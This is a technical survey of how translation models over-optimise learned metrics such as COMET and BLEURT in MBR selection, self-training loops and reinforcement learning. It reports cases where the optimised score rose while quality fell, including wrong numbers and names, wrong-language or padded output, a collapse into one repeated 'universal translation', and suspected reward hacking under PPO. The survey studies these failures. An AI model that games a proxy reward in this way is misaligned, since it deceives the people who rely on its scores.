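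$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of real quality, $K$ is the maximum divergence allowed during selection, $M$ is the number of human comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more selection can't raise the limit, because the comparisons hold too little information.

Their experiments agree. As they increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score rose in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which grows by only 40% over that range. A fit to $\ln M$ was nearly as good for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is uncertain, but either way the returns diminish quickly. If translation metrics behave like these reward models, collecting many more ratings would therefore delay over-optimisation only modestly.

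A rise followed by a fall is one of several possible outcomes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three others: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

In translation, one round of selection has produced both improvement and apparent decline. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, used CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 candidates from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Four bilingual raters scored 50 English-to-Japanese segments per setting on a 100-point scale. Going from one candidate to 1,024 raised the average score from 44.7 to 67.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Selection clearly helped, though quality could have peaked at a number of candidates between these two, which the raters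 did not judge.

For translation from English to Icelandic, which has much less training data, BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words) fell for every model except the largest, while the neural metrics kept rising. Tan and colleagues inspected the output and found that it often switched into unrelated languages such as Chinese. They had no human ratings for Icelandic, but such switching is hard to explain as good paraphrasing.

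An independent test suggests why CometKiwi let these translations through. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) collects examples of 68 types of translation error to test which ones metrics miss. In the follow-up, *ACES* (2023), 2,000 examples pair a correct translation with one in the wrong language. CometKiwi's result corresponds to scoring the correct one higher about 35% of the time, compared with 83% for BLEU. CometKiwi's input does not specify which language the user wanted.

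### What averaging over pseudo-references removes

The averaging in MBR selection does remove some error. To see how much, split the score of candidate $h$ against pseudo-reference $r$ into three parts:

$$u(h, r) = Q(h) + B(h) + N(h, r)$$

$N$ is noise that changes from one pseudo-reference to the next, for example because $h$ happens to share a phrase with one of them. $B$ is the part of the metric's error on $h$ that is the same for every pseudo-reference. If the noise is independent, averaging over $|R|$ pseudo-references divides the variance of $N$ by $|R|$ but does not change $B$.

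If all three parts have a standard deviation of 1, quality accounts for a third of the variance in scores with one pseudo-reference and 49.8% with 100, and its share can never exceed half. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them has a large $B$. When the candidates also serve as pseudo-references, a larger pool both reduces the noise and increases the selection on $B$. In the regret limit of Ichihara and colleagues, the metric's error term plays the same role as $B$.

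### Wrong numbers and wrong names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this exaggeration to find metrics' faults. If selection exaggerates a metric's errors, those errors should be visible in the selected translations. They trained two ordinary translation models, German to English and English to German, and drew 100 random samples for each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction. They then ran MBR on the same samples, using chrF++, BLEU and two early versions of COMET in turn as the utility metric. One COMET version was trained on direct assessments (2020) and the other on MQM scores (2021).

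They read the output and noticed that COMET often selected translations with the wrong number or name, even when most of the samples had the right one. In one example, the selected translation gives 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band. They then checked the whole test set automatically, comparing numbers with the source and people's names with a human reference. The table gives F1 scores in percent (higher is better).

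| Selected by | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search (no metric) | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

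The automatic check is crude. It counts "15:00" as a mismatch for "3 pm", for example, and even the human references scored only about 93% on numbers. So Amrhein and Sennrich checked the flagged numbers by hand. Genuine errors made up 4.4% of all numbers with BLEU as the utility, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version.

They next measured how much such errors lower a COMET score. They took a human translation, changed one detail, and recorded how far its average score against the 100 samples fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068 and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. Two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, three times the penalty for a wrong number. In an earlier WMT test, COMET usually scored a correct translation higher than a copy with swapped numbers. The two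 results are compatible because a wrong number does lower the score, but by so little that slightly better wording elsewhere in the sentence can outweigh it.

When Amrhein and Sennrich replaced the sampled pseudo-references with two human references, all the penalties grew, but the metric still penalised a changed noun about five times as heavily as a changed number. Poor pseudo-references were therefore not the main cause of the error. It behaves like $B$, so more or better pseudo-references would not remove it.

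Amrhein and Sennrich also tried to repair COMET by retraining it. To the roughly 640,000 rated translations in its training data they added about 61,000 with a corrupted number or name, whose ratings they lowered by a fixed penalty. With the largest penalty, the retrained COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of number and name error than to changed nouns. It was still not sensitive enough to a single wrong digit, and the translations it selected still had more wrong numbers than those selected with BLEU. Its agreement with human ratings of whole systems hardly changed, so the standard test of a metric would have revealed neither the fault nor the partial repair. They suspect that the pretrained encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, gives different numbers very similar representations, which fine-tuning may not be able to undo.

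COMET-22 uses the same family of encoder, so it could well have inherited the fault, but the evidence on newer metrics is indirect. The 2023 ACES results on more than 24,000 mistranslations of many kinds correspond to a correct choice about 81% of the time for CometKiwi, 70% for COMET-22 and 58% for chrF. The newer metrics are better than character matching at detecting mistranslations in general, but they still miss many, and these overall figures don't separate out errors in numbers and names.

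There is some later evidence for names. A 2025 shared task on translating them combined COMET with M-ETA, a measure from *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2024) that checks each name against a hand-made list of valid translations. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) found that its three approaches had similar COMET scores, although Google's Gemini model translated the names better. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) describes a related fault in a COMET QE metric. Systems with high scores often made a text about one person seem to be about two, for instance by switching between masculine and feminine nouns.

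Newer learned metrics probably still penalise wrong names too lightly. They may also penalise wrong numbers too lightly, but this is less certain, as is the extent. A developer could repeat Amrhein and Sennrich's sensitivity test on a current metric with little effort before using that metric to select training data.

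## Repeating the round: the experiment in which COMET rose and other scores fell

MBR selection is too slow for on-demand translation. Developers can instead train the model on the selected translations, after which ordinary beam search should produce similar ones without any metric. If the trained model is better than the one that supplied the candidates, developers may want to repeat the process, using the new model to generate the candidates.

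Guttmann, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024), in *Chasing COMET*, ran up to three rounds of minimum Bayes risk selection. In Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, COMET-22 rose in every round, but most of the other scores fell in the third.

The researchers worked in Poznań, at the company Laniqo and at Adam Mickiewicz University. Their main aim was to improve models for specialised subjects and for language pairs with little training data. They expected some overfitting to COMET-22, so they added other metrics. Three of the four had already used COMET to select translations between Czech and Ukrainian, in *Adam Mickiewicz University at WMT 2022* (Nowakowski, Pałka and colleagues, 2022). That system pooled candidates from several models and used QE metrics and MBR to find the one with the best expected COMET score. It came first in the automatic evaluation in both directions. It selected translations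 when translating, whereas the 2024 experiments used the selection during training.

### The loop

Each round has four steps:

1. The current model translates every source sentence in the training set by beam search with a beam of 50, which yields 50 candidates per sentence.
2. MBR selection with COMET-22 as the utility metric keeps one of the 50.
3. The researchers train the model further on the source sentences paired with the selected translations. They use COMET-22 scores on a separate validation set to decide when to end this training.
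4. From the copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints), they take the one with the highest COMET-22 score on the validation set. That checkpoint translates the training set again for the next round.

COMET-22 therefore influences the result twice, first through the choice of training data and then through the choice of checkpoint. Guttmann and colleagues used the metric during training "to ensure fitting to this metric", and ended the rounds when other metrics began to fall.

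They chose beam search over random sampling because sampling usually needs many more candidates, which would take a lot of compute for millions of sentences. Before settling on 50 candidates, they tried between 10 and 500, from both beam search and top-k sampling. As the number of beam search candidates grew, the learned metrics rose quickly and then slowly, while the lexical metrics got worse. On an English–German medical test set, top-k sampling at temperature 1 did slightly better than beam search on the learned metrics but had the lowest chrF score. So selection alone, before any training, could already improve learned metrics while worsening lexical ones. Beam search lists contain fewer improbable translations than random samples do, so a loop built on samples might drift sooner, though nobody seems to have compared the two over several rounds.

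Repetition could compound a fault in the metric. Suppose COMET-22, like its predecessors, gives high scores to translations with wrong years. Training on those translations would make the model slightly more likely to get years wrong, so more of the next round's 50 candidates would contain the mistake. If those candidates also serve as pseudo-references, as they do in most MBR experiments, the average score would also shift in favour of translations with the mistake. Guttmann and colleagues did not look for such errors in the output, so this is only a plausible mechanism.

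### Three rounds from Czech to Ukrainian

The researchers first trained a Transformer, the standard neural network for translation, from scratch on about 8 million Czech–Ukrainian sentence pairs. For the loop, they kept the Czech half of this corpus and replaced the Ukrainian half with the model's selected translations, so the only new information in each round came from COMET-22's scores. If the 50 candidates for each sentence also served as pseudo-references, one round required about 20 billion scores.

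The researchers tried three ways of training on the first selection. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which changes the model in small steps, raised COMET-22 on the WMT22 test set from 0.8721 to 0.8803. Fine-tuning at a learning rate 40 times higher raised it to 0.8844. Resuming the original training where it had left off, but with the new data, raised it to 0.8852, and they used this method for the later rounds.

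They tested every round on FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into about 200 languages, and on the test set from WMT's 2022 contest. UniTE-DA is a version of UniTE trained on direct assessments. A higher score is better on every metric.

| Metric | FLORES-200: baseline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | WMT22: baseline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
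| COMET-22 (utility) | 0.8779 | 0.8864 | 0.8888 | 0.8901 | 0.8721 | 0.8852 | 0.8885 | 0.8896 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8449 | 0.8540 | 0.8557 | 0.8562 | 0.8046 | 0.8162 | 0.8183 | 0.8174 |
| UniTE | 0.4441 | 0.4824 | 0.4882 | 0.4873 | 0.3744 | 0.4236 | 0.4349 | 0.4312 |
| UniTE-DA | 0.9017 | 0.9086 | 0.9099 | 0.9097 | 0.8795 | 0.8890 | 0.8900 | 0.8887 |
| BLEURT | 0.7466 | 0.7557 | 0.7567 | 0.7557 | 0.7498 | 0.7639 | 0.7641 | 0.7578 |
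| chrF | 52.0 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 60.0 | 60.3 | 60.1 |
| BLEU | 22.2 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 31.1 | 33.0 | 32.6 | 31.9 |

The first round improved every score on both test sets. In the second round, BLEU began to fall and the other six still rose. In the third round, COMET-22 was the only score to rise on WMT22. On FLORES-200, CometKiwi rose too, by 0.0005.

Guttmann and colleagues conclude that the model was overfitting to COMET-22 and that this harmed the translations. By the held-out metrics, the model after round three was worse than after round two but still better than the baseline. All seven scores were above the baseline on both test sets, although BLEU on FLORES-200 was only 0.1 higher. On WMT22, BLEU's gain over the baseline fell from 1.9 points after round one to 0.8 after round three. BLEURT's gain fell from a peak of 0.0143 to 0.0080, which was less than its gain after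 round one. The other held-out metrics fell much less. The gain in chrF, for instance, fell from a peak of 1.9 points to 1.7.

The gains in COMET-22 itself shrank quickly. On WMT22 they were 0.0131, 0.0033 and 0.0011, so the first round supplied three quarters of the total. Gains would shrink like this if each round of training made the candidates more alike and left selection with less to choose from. But the researchers did not measure how much the candidates varied, and gains could also shrink because the model was nearing the limit of what it could learn from its own output.

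WMT22 is the cleaner of the two tests because the researchers chose checkpoints by their COMET-22 scores on validation data from FLORES-200, the other test set. This may be one reason why the third round's effects look milder on FLORES-200.

### How firm the decline is

Most of the changes in the table are small. Lavie and colleagues estimated how far each metric must move before human ratings are likely to differ significantly, and no single round moved COMET-22, CometKiwi, BLEU or chrF that far. Over three rounds, only the rise in COMET-22, the metric being optimised, just exceeded its threshold, at 0.0175 on WMT22 against 0.017. The thresholds are a rough guide at best, because they come from other languages and longer segments.

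Guttmann and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to test for significant improvements. They redrew the test sentences at random 1,000 times and checked how consistently the newer model beat the older one. They marked the results for chrF, COMET-22 and BLEURT, comparing each round with the one before:

| Change | Significant on FLORES-200 | Significant on WMT22 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline to round 1 | chrF, COMET-22, BLEURT | chrF, COMET-22, BLEURT |
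| Round 1 to round 2 | COMET-22 | chrF, COMET-22 |
| Round 2 to round 3 | none | none |

So even COMET-22's rise in the third round could be due to chance, although it was similar on both test sets. The researchers don't say whether any of the falls are statistically significant.

Their English–German results help a little in judging whether the falls in BLEURT are real. In those experiments they marked BLEURT gains of 0.0040 to 0.0050 as significant. The fall on WMT22 was larger, at 0.0063, so it probably wasn't just an accident of which sentences were in the test set. The fall on FLORES-200 was only 0.0010, the same size as the preceding rise, which was not significant, so the evidence for a real decline in BLEURT comes mainly from WMT22.

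Resampling sentences also does not account for random variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models, and Guttmann and colleagues report no repeated runs. A difference of 0.001 between two checkpoints could easily come from this variation.

If the falls are real, they could have two causes. The model may have learned features that raise COMET-22 without improving the translation, which is over-optimisation. Or it may have deteriorated because it trained repeatedly on its own output, which would happen to some extent with any selection metric. Running the same rounds on plain beam search output, with no selection, would separate the two, but the paper has no such control, so the size of each effect is unknown. Over-optimisation is the more likely explanation, because general deterioration should lower COMET-22 along with the other scores, and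 COMET-22 held steady or rose. The lack of a control also means that some of the first round's improvement might have come from training on the model's own translations rather than from selecting the best of them.

BLEU's decline is weak evidence about quality, because freer paraphrasing lowers BLEU even when the translations are just as good. In the 2021 experiment by Freitag and colleagues, BLEU fell while raters found fewer errors. BLEURT allows for paraphrase, so paraphrasing is a less likely explanation for its fall, but BLEURT is also a learned metric with its own faults.

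The experiment shows that automatic metrics which had agreed began to disagree. It is reasonable to suspect that COMET-22 was the one in error, because the loop was optimising it. No human rated the output of any round, so it is unknown whether the round-three translations would look worse to a Ukrainian reader, or by how much.

### From English to German, where COMET stopped rising as well

The English–German experiment ended differently. The researchers took a general model trained on about 400 million sentence pairs and fine-tuned it on a mixture of one million biomedical and one million general pairs. They then ran two rounds on about two million English biomedical sentences without using human translations. The table gives the fine-tuned model's scores before the first round and after each round.

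| Test set | Subject | COMET-22: before | Round 1 | Round 2 | BLEURT: before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khresmoi | medical | 0.8682 | 0.8728 | 0.8727 | 0.7749 | 0.7792 | 0.7791 |
| WMT22 Medline | medical | 0.8525 | 0.8540 | 0.8543 | 0.7541 | 0.7530 | 0.7535 |
| FLORES-200 | general | 0.8756 | 0.8787 | 0.8766 | 0.7744 | 0.7766 | 0.7748 |
| Statmt | general | 0.8427 | 0.8468 | 0.8460 | 0.7107 | 0.7132 | 0.7119 |

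In round two COMET-22 fell on three of the four test sets, though on Khresmoi by only 0.0001. The seven metrics mostly moved together, but the direction depended on the kind of text. All seven fell on the two general sets and rose slightly on Medline, and they hardly changed on Khresmoi. Guttmann and colleagues treated a gain on medical text combined with a loss on general text as a possible sign of overfitting to the biomedical domain, and they stopped there. A developer watching only COMET-22 would have noticed this failure if the test data included some general text. In the Czech–Ukrainian experiment, COMET-22 gave no warning on either test set.

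Several things could explain why COMET-22 did not keep rising. The English–German rounds used the low learning rate, which had produced the smallest gains for Czech–Ukrainian. They also used a quarter as many sentences and started from a model trained on far more data. Because all of these differed at once, along with the language pair and the subject, the experiment can't show which mattered.

A further test casts doubt on how much the medical sentences contributed. The researchers ran one round on two million general sentences instead. On Khresmoi the model scored 0.8720 on COMET-22, almost the same as the 0.8728 from medical sentences, and its BLEURT score was slightly higher (0.7799 against 0.7792). On Statmt it did much better, with 0.8629 on COMET-22 against 0.8468. Selection seems to have improved the model's translation in general without teaching it much about medicine. That makes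 sense, since a model can't learn a medical term from its own output if none of its 50 candidates contains it.

### Two utility metrics for Hausa

The third experiment compared two utility metrics, COMET-22 and AfriCOMET, over a single round of English–Hausa translation. Hausa is a major West African language with comparatively little training data, and the researchers had 3.1 million sentence pairs after filtering. The two metrics share a basic design, but COMET-22's encoder covers about 100 languages, while AfriCOMET's concentrates on 17 African languages and three widely used ones. AfriCOMET's developers had found that it agrees with human raters on English–Hausa more closely than COMET-22 does, so one might expect it to select better training data.

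The table shows how much each score rose above the baseline for each metric used for selection. NTREX is a second general test set.

| Scored by | FLORES-200: selected by COMET-22 | FLORES-200: selected by AfriCOMET | NTREX: selected by COMET-22 | NTREX: selected by AfriCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | +0.0151 | +0.0123 | +0.0156 | +0.0125 |
| AfriCOMET | +0.0223 | +0.0255 | +0.0246 | +0.0262 |
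| CometKiwi | +0.0110 | +0.0041 | +0.0161 | +0.0099 |
| BLEURT | +0.0152 | +0.0130 | +0.0195 | +0.0165 |
| chrF | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.0 |

Each metric rose most when it was used for selection, but selecting by either metric also produced most of the other's gain. Selecting by COMET-22 achieved 87% of AfriCOMET's best gain on FLORES-200 and 94% on NTREX. Selecting by AfriCOMET achieved 81% and 80% of COMET-22's best gain. This suggests that only a small part of the gain in a first round is specific to the metric used for selection. The share of the gain that is error could be larger, because if two metrics with such similar designs overrate the same translations, both scores will rise without a real improvement.

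BLEURT, UniTE and CometKiwi all gave higher scores to the model trained on COMET-22's selections. Guttmann and colleagues infer that a broad metric may be good enough even for a language with little data, so developers may not need to build a special one. CometKiwi's scores are a reason for caution, because its gain on FLORES-200 was almost three times as large when COMET-22 made the selection. COMET-22 may have chosen better translations, but CometKiwi was trained on the same human ratings and may share some of COMET-22's errors. The same doubt applies to CometKiwi's continued rise in round three of the Czech–Ukrainian experiment.

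The researchers ran only one round for Hausa, so nobody knows whether selecting by AfriCOMET, whose scores agree more closely with human ratings, would have delayed the fall in other scores.

### Later work

No study published by late 2026 appears to have repeated the three rounds for translation. The closest is *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026), which applies repeated MBR selection and training to models that mark the errors in a translation. The resulting models outperformed ones fine-tuned on human annotations. That is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't test whether COMET can be over-optimised, because the task and the utility are different.

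More recent evidence confirms the split between metrics within a single round. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports that MBR with COMET as the utility and 256 pseudo-references raised COMET by 8.0 points on the 100-point scale and lowered BLEU by 0.5, compared with choosing output by its probability under the model. Every metric used as the utility rose more than the metrics not used for selection, and two variants of MBR showed the same pattern. Increasing the number of pseudo-references from 4 to 256 nevertheless improved all the scores, including those of the held-out metrics. This fits the idea that averaging removes some of the noise in a metric's scores but not its systematic errors.

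Laniqo kept using metrics to select translations in 2025. For a contest on translating specialised terms correctly, Guttmann, Charkiewicz and colleagues (2025) chose among candidates using several QE metrics and term accuracy (*Laniqo at WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*). For that year's general translation contest, the company adapted EuroLLM-9B, an open language model for European languages, and applied MBR and QE metrics to its output. Human raters judged the results, though this system did not use the 2024 loop.

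The WMT25 organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi et al., 2025) that their ranking might favour systems that used MBR or QE reranking. The ranking combined five automatic scores, including those from xCOMET and a larger CometKiwi, into a single score called AutoRank, where 1 is best. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) later reported these scores alongside the human ratings.

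For Czech to Ukrainian, Laniqo ranked 15th by both AutoRank and human score among the 18 machine systems that people rated, with a human score of 83.4 out of 100. For English to Italian, its AutoRank of 7.6 was the tenth best of 18, but raters gave it the lowest score, 53.4. Unmodified EuroLLM-9B had a much worse AutoRank of 15.2, but raters scored it significantly higher than Laniqo, at 56.6.

That comparison may understate the base model's quality, because the organisers ran EuroLLM-9B with a generic prompt that may not have suited it. However, Laniqo's tuning data did not include Italian, so the tuning may have damaged the model's Italian regardless of any effect the metrics had afterwards. That could explain the low human score, but not why the output scored so much higher than the base model's in automatic evaluation.

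## Other training loops that optimise a learned metric

The Czech–Ukrainian experiment, in which COMET-22 rose while other scores fell, covered one language pair, one metric and one selection method. Other researchers have trained translation models to score well on BLEURT, MetricX and several QE metrics, using from one round of training to thousands of small updates. Some also found that the metric they optimised rose while others fell, and some saw a complete collapse. A few found no harm on the checks they used.

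### Selecting only once

In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein and Freitag (2023) ran a single round of selecting translations by MBR or QE reranking and fine-tuning the model on them. The tuned model outperformed the original.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, made more use of the ranking. MBR scores every candidate, so they could pair a high-ranked translation $y^+$ with a low-ranked one $y^-$ and train the model to favour the first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by minimising

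$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_0(y^+\mid x)}{P_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\lambda$ controls how close the model stays to $P_0$. The trained model achieved gains like those of MBR without the computation needed for selection at translation time.

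In both cases the candidates come from a model that has not yet trained on the metric's choices. The selection still exaggerates the metric's errors, but those errors can't build up from one round to the next.

### Reinforced Self-Training

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, generated candidates rarely and trained on each batch several times. In a Grow step, the current model sampled many translations of every source sentence, and a version of MetricX that needs no reference translation scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. In an Improve step, the researchers fine-tuned the model on every translation that scored above a threshold. They then raised the threshold in stages from 0.7 to 0.99, fine-tuning again each time on the smaller set that remained. The original human translations stayed in the pool but also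 had to score above the threshold.

MBR selection keeps exactly one translation per sentence. A threshold can keep many translations of an easy sentence and none of a hard one, so hard sentences probably drop out as the threshold rises.

The reward, which was the average MetricX score out of 100, rose with every Improve step on all three language pairs tested. For German to English, the researchers also compared ReST with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new translations throughout training and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

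| Training, German to English | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO | 71.6 |

Human raters then scored translations from several ReST models and from the baseline, a model trained only on human translations, on a scale from 0 to 6. Every ReST model scored significantly higher than the baseline, but the raters' ranking of the ReST models did not match their ranking by reward. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that one Grow step is best by human ratings, even though the reward keeps rising with more Grow steps. They think the metric becomes less reliable as the model's output moves away from the kind of text the metric learned from.

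That is better evidence than the Czech–Ukrainian experiment, because people rated the output. It also suggests that over-optimisation can begin as early as the second round of sampling. The paper proposes having people rate fresh output between Grow steps and retraining the metric on those ratings, but it does not test this remedy.

The metric also reached its maximum, above the score of the human references, when the researchers took a model after three Improve steps and kept the best of 200 samples for each sentence. Once the metric is at its maximum, it can't be used to tell further improvements from errors.

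PPO raised the reward by only 0.7 points over the baseline, yet BLEU fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST left BLEU unchanged. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect reward hacking, but the gain in reward was so small that unstable training seems at least as likely.

### Many small rounds with a QE metric

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, selected more often and in much smaller batches. In each round, they sampled eight translations from the model for each of 1,024 source sentences, then fine-tuned it on the translation of each sentence that a QE metric scored highest. They ran 10 rounds with the general language model Llama-2-7B and 20 with NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model covering 200 languages. The 20 rounds used about 20,000 sentences in total, compared with 8 million per round for Czech–Ukrainian.

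They tested both models on two groups of languages, one with plenty of training data and one with little, and used BLEURT as the main check. With an early COMET QE metric as the reward, BLEURT fell while the reward rose in three of the four combinations of model and language group. In two of these, BLEURT rose before it fell, and in the third it fell from the start.

The worst result on the test sets came from NLLB on English, Ukrainian and Czech. The table compares the model before and after the rounds, with and without a penalty the researchers devised in response.

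| Direction | COMET-22: before | No penalty | With penalty | BLEURT: before | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

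Without the penalty, BLEURT fell by 18 points on average and COMET-22 rose by 2.4. The two metrics diverged most for Czech to Ukrainian, where COMET-22 rose by 16.5 points and BLEURT fell by 13.3. This model even scored higher on COMET-22 than the one trained with the penalty.

He et al. inspected the output and found two common kinds of bad translation that scored well: text of the wrong length and text in the wrong language. For a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, a correct English translation had a reward of 2.84. A translation that went on to list five rules for responsible drinking had a reward of 5.60, and one written in German had 4.58.

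Such errors were rare at first and surged later in training. Similar compounding seemed plausible in the Czech–Ukrainian rounds, but nobody had checked for it.

The penalty is a simple filter that compares the lengths of the source and translation and identifies the translation's language. If a candidate fails either check, it can't be selected, whatever its QE score. With this filter, BLEURT rose throughout training in all four combinations. The reward grew more slowly than before, and in one combination it fell, so the better model had the lower reward.

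The filter catches only what a short program can detect. It misses invented details in translations of normal length, and language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text. The only human evaluation was between English and Chinese, where professional translators compared the filtered Llama model with its starting point. They judged the new translation as good or better in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. They did not see output from any of the collapsed models.

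A fault in the metric was not enough to cause a collapse. With the same reward and low-resource languages, Llama gained 11 BLEURT points without a filter, about as much as with one. A metric can only select bad translations that the model produces, and Llama may have produced too few in the wrong language for training to reinforce that error.

### Universal translations

Minimum risk training doesn't select translations for the model to imitate. It uses the metric's scores to adjust the probabilities of all the candidates at once. Training minimises

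$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,r)}\;\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}(x)} P(y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(y,r)$$

where $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is a set of candidates for source $x$, $r$ is a human reference, and $\Delta$ is a loss that is low when the metric's score is high. The model lowers the total by moving probability towards high-scoring candidates.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used this method to look for faults in metrics. They trained ordinary translation models in six directions, then continued training against one metric at a time, with 12 beam search candidates per sentence. For English to German, the table shows the percentage change in each score when the metric used for training reached its highest value. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

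| Trained against | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| COMET | −14.8 | −3.0 | +1.7 | +13.4 | +10.9 |
| UniTE | −31.7 | −11.5 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +19.1 |
| BLEURT | −100.0 | −107.5 | +15.0 | −435.0 | −423.1 |

BLEURT rose by 15% and every other score fell sharply. Instead of translating, the model produced the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and helpful staff, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a near copy for another 386. Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations because they score well against any reference. The hotel review scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you", while the real translations in the Czech–Ukrainian rounds averaged about 0.76.

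Entropy measures how varied a set of sentences is. The human references had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the value for 3,003 different sentences. The output of the model trained against BLEURT had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 sentences used equally often.

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English–German training corpus, which would make such text easy for the model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT's training data, much of it synthetic, has a similar bias. Poor pseudo-references can't be the cause, because training used human references throughout.

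The collapse also depended on the language. For the three directions into English, BLEURT peaked within 550 training steps and the other scores stayed fairly steady. For English to German, BLEURT kept rising for 5,750 steps. Training against COMET or UniTE caused no collapse in any direction but always lowered BLEU. Some of that fall may reflect harmless paraphrasing. Adding the ordinary training loss or a second metric prevented the collapse seen with BLEURT.

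### Reinforcement learning with a metric as the reward

Some models trained against a learned metric have not got worse on other checks. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) trained a model with PPO on English–German sentence pairs that a COMET QE metric had rated highly. They compared it with reranking 100 candidate translations by the same metric.

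| Method, English to German | COMET QE (optimised) | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.0 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 44.7 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 36.0 |
| QE reranking | 53.8 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 31.5 |

Ramos and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning improves a wider range of metrics, while reranking may overfit. But PPO may look safer only because it raised the optimised score by less, 2.7 points compared with 11.8 for reranking. Comparing the two at the same QE score would be a fairer test.

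More recent work mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model samples a group of $G$ translations of one sentence, and the algorithm converts their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Dividing by $s$ matters for over-optimisation because, when all the translations in a group are about equally good, the remaining differences in reward may be mostly metric error, and the division scales them up to the same size as real differences in quality in other groups.

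Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SSR-Zero*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to translate between English and Chinese. They used 13,130 source sentences, 16 translations per sentence and four passes through the data, or about 410 batches. In the main version, the reward was the model's own score for its translations, from 0 to 100. Other versions used COMET-22 or CometKiwi as the reward, or added COMET-22 to the model's own score. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, but the researchers switched it off because results were better without it.

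Yang and colleagues evaluated the models with the largest versions of xCOMET and CometKiwi. With CometKiwi as the reward, the average of the two scores rose from 74.0 to 87.9 for translation into English and from 75.3 to 86.8 for translation into Chinese. With self-judgement as the reward, the averages were 87.4 and 86.4. They conclude that metrics trained on human ratings make better rewards than self-judgement.

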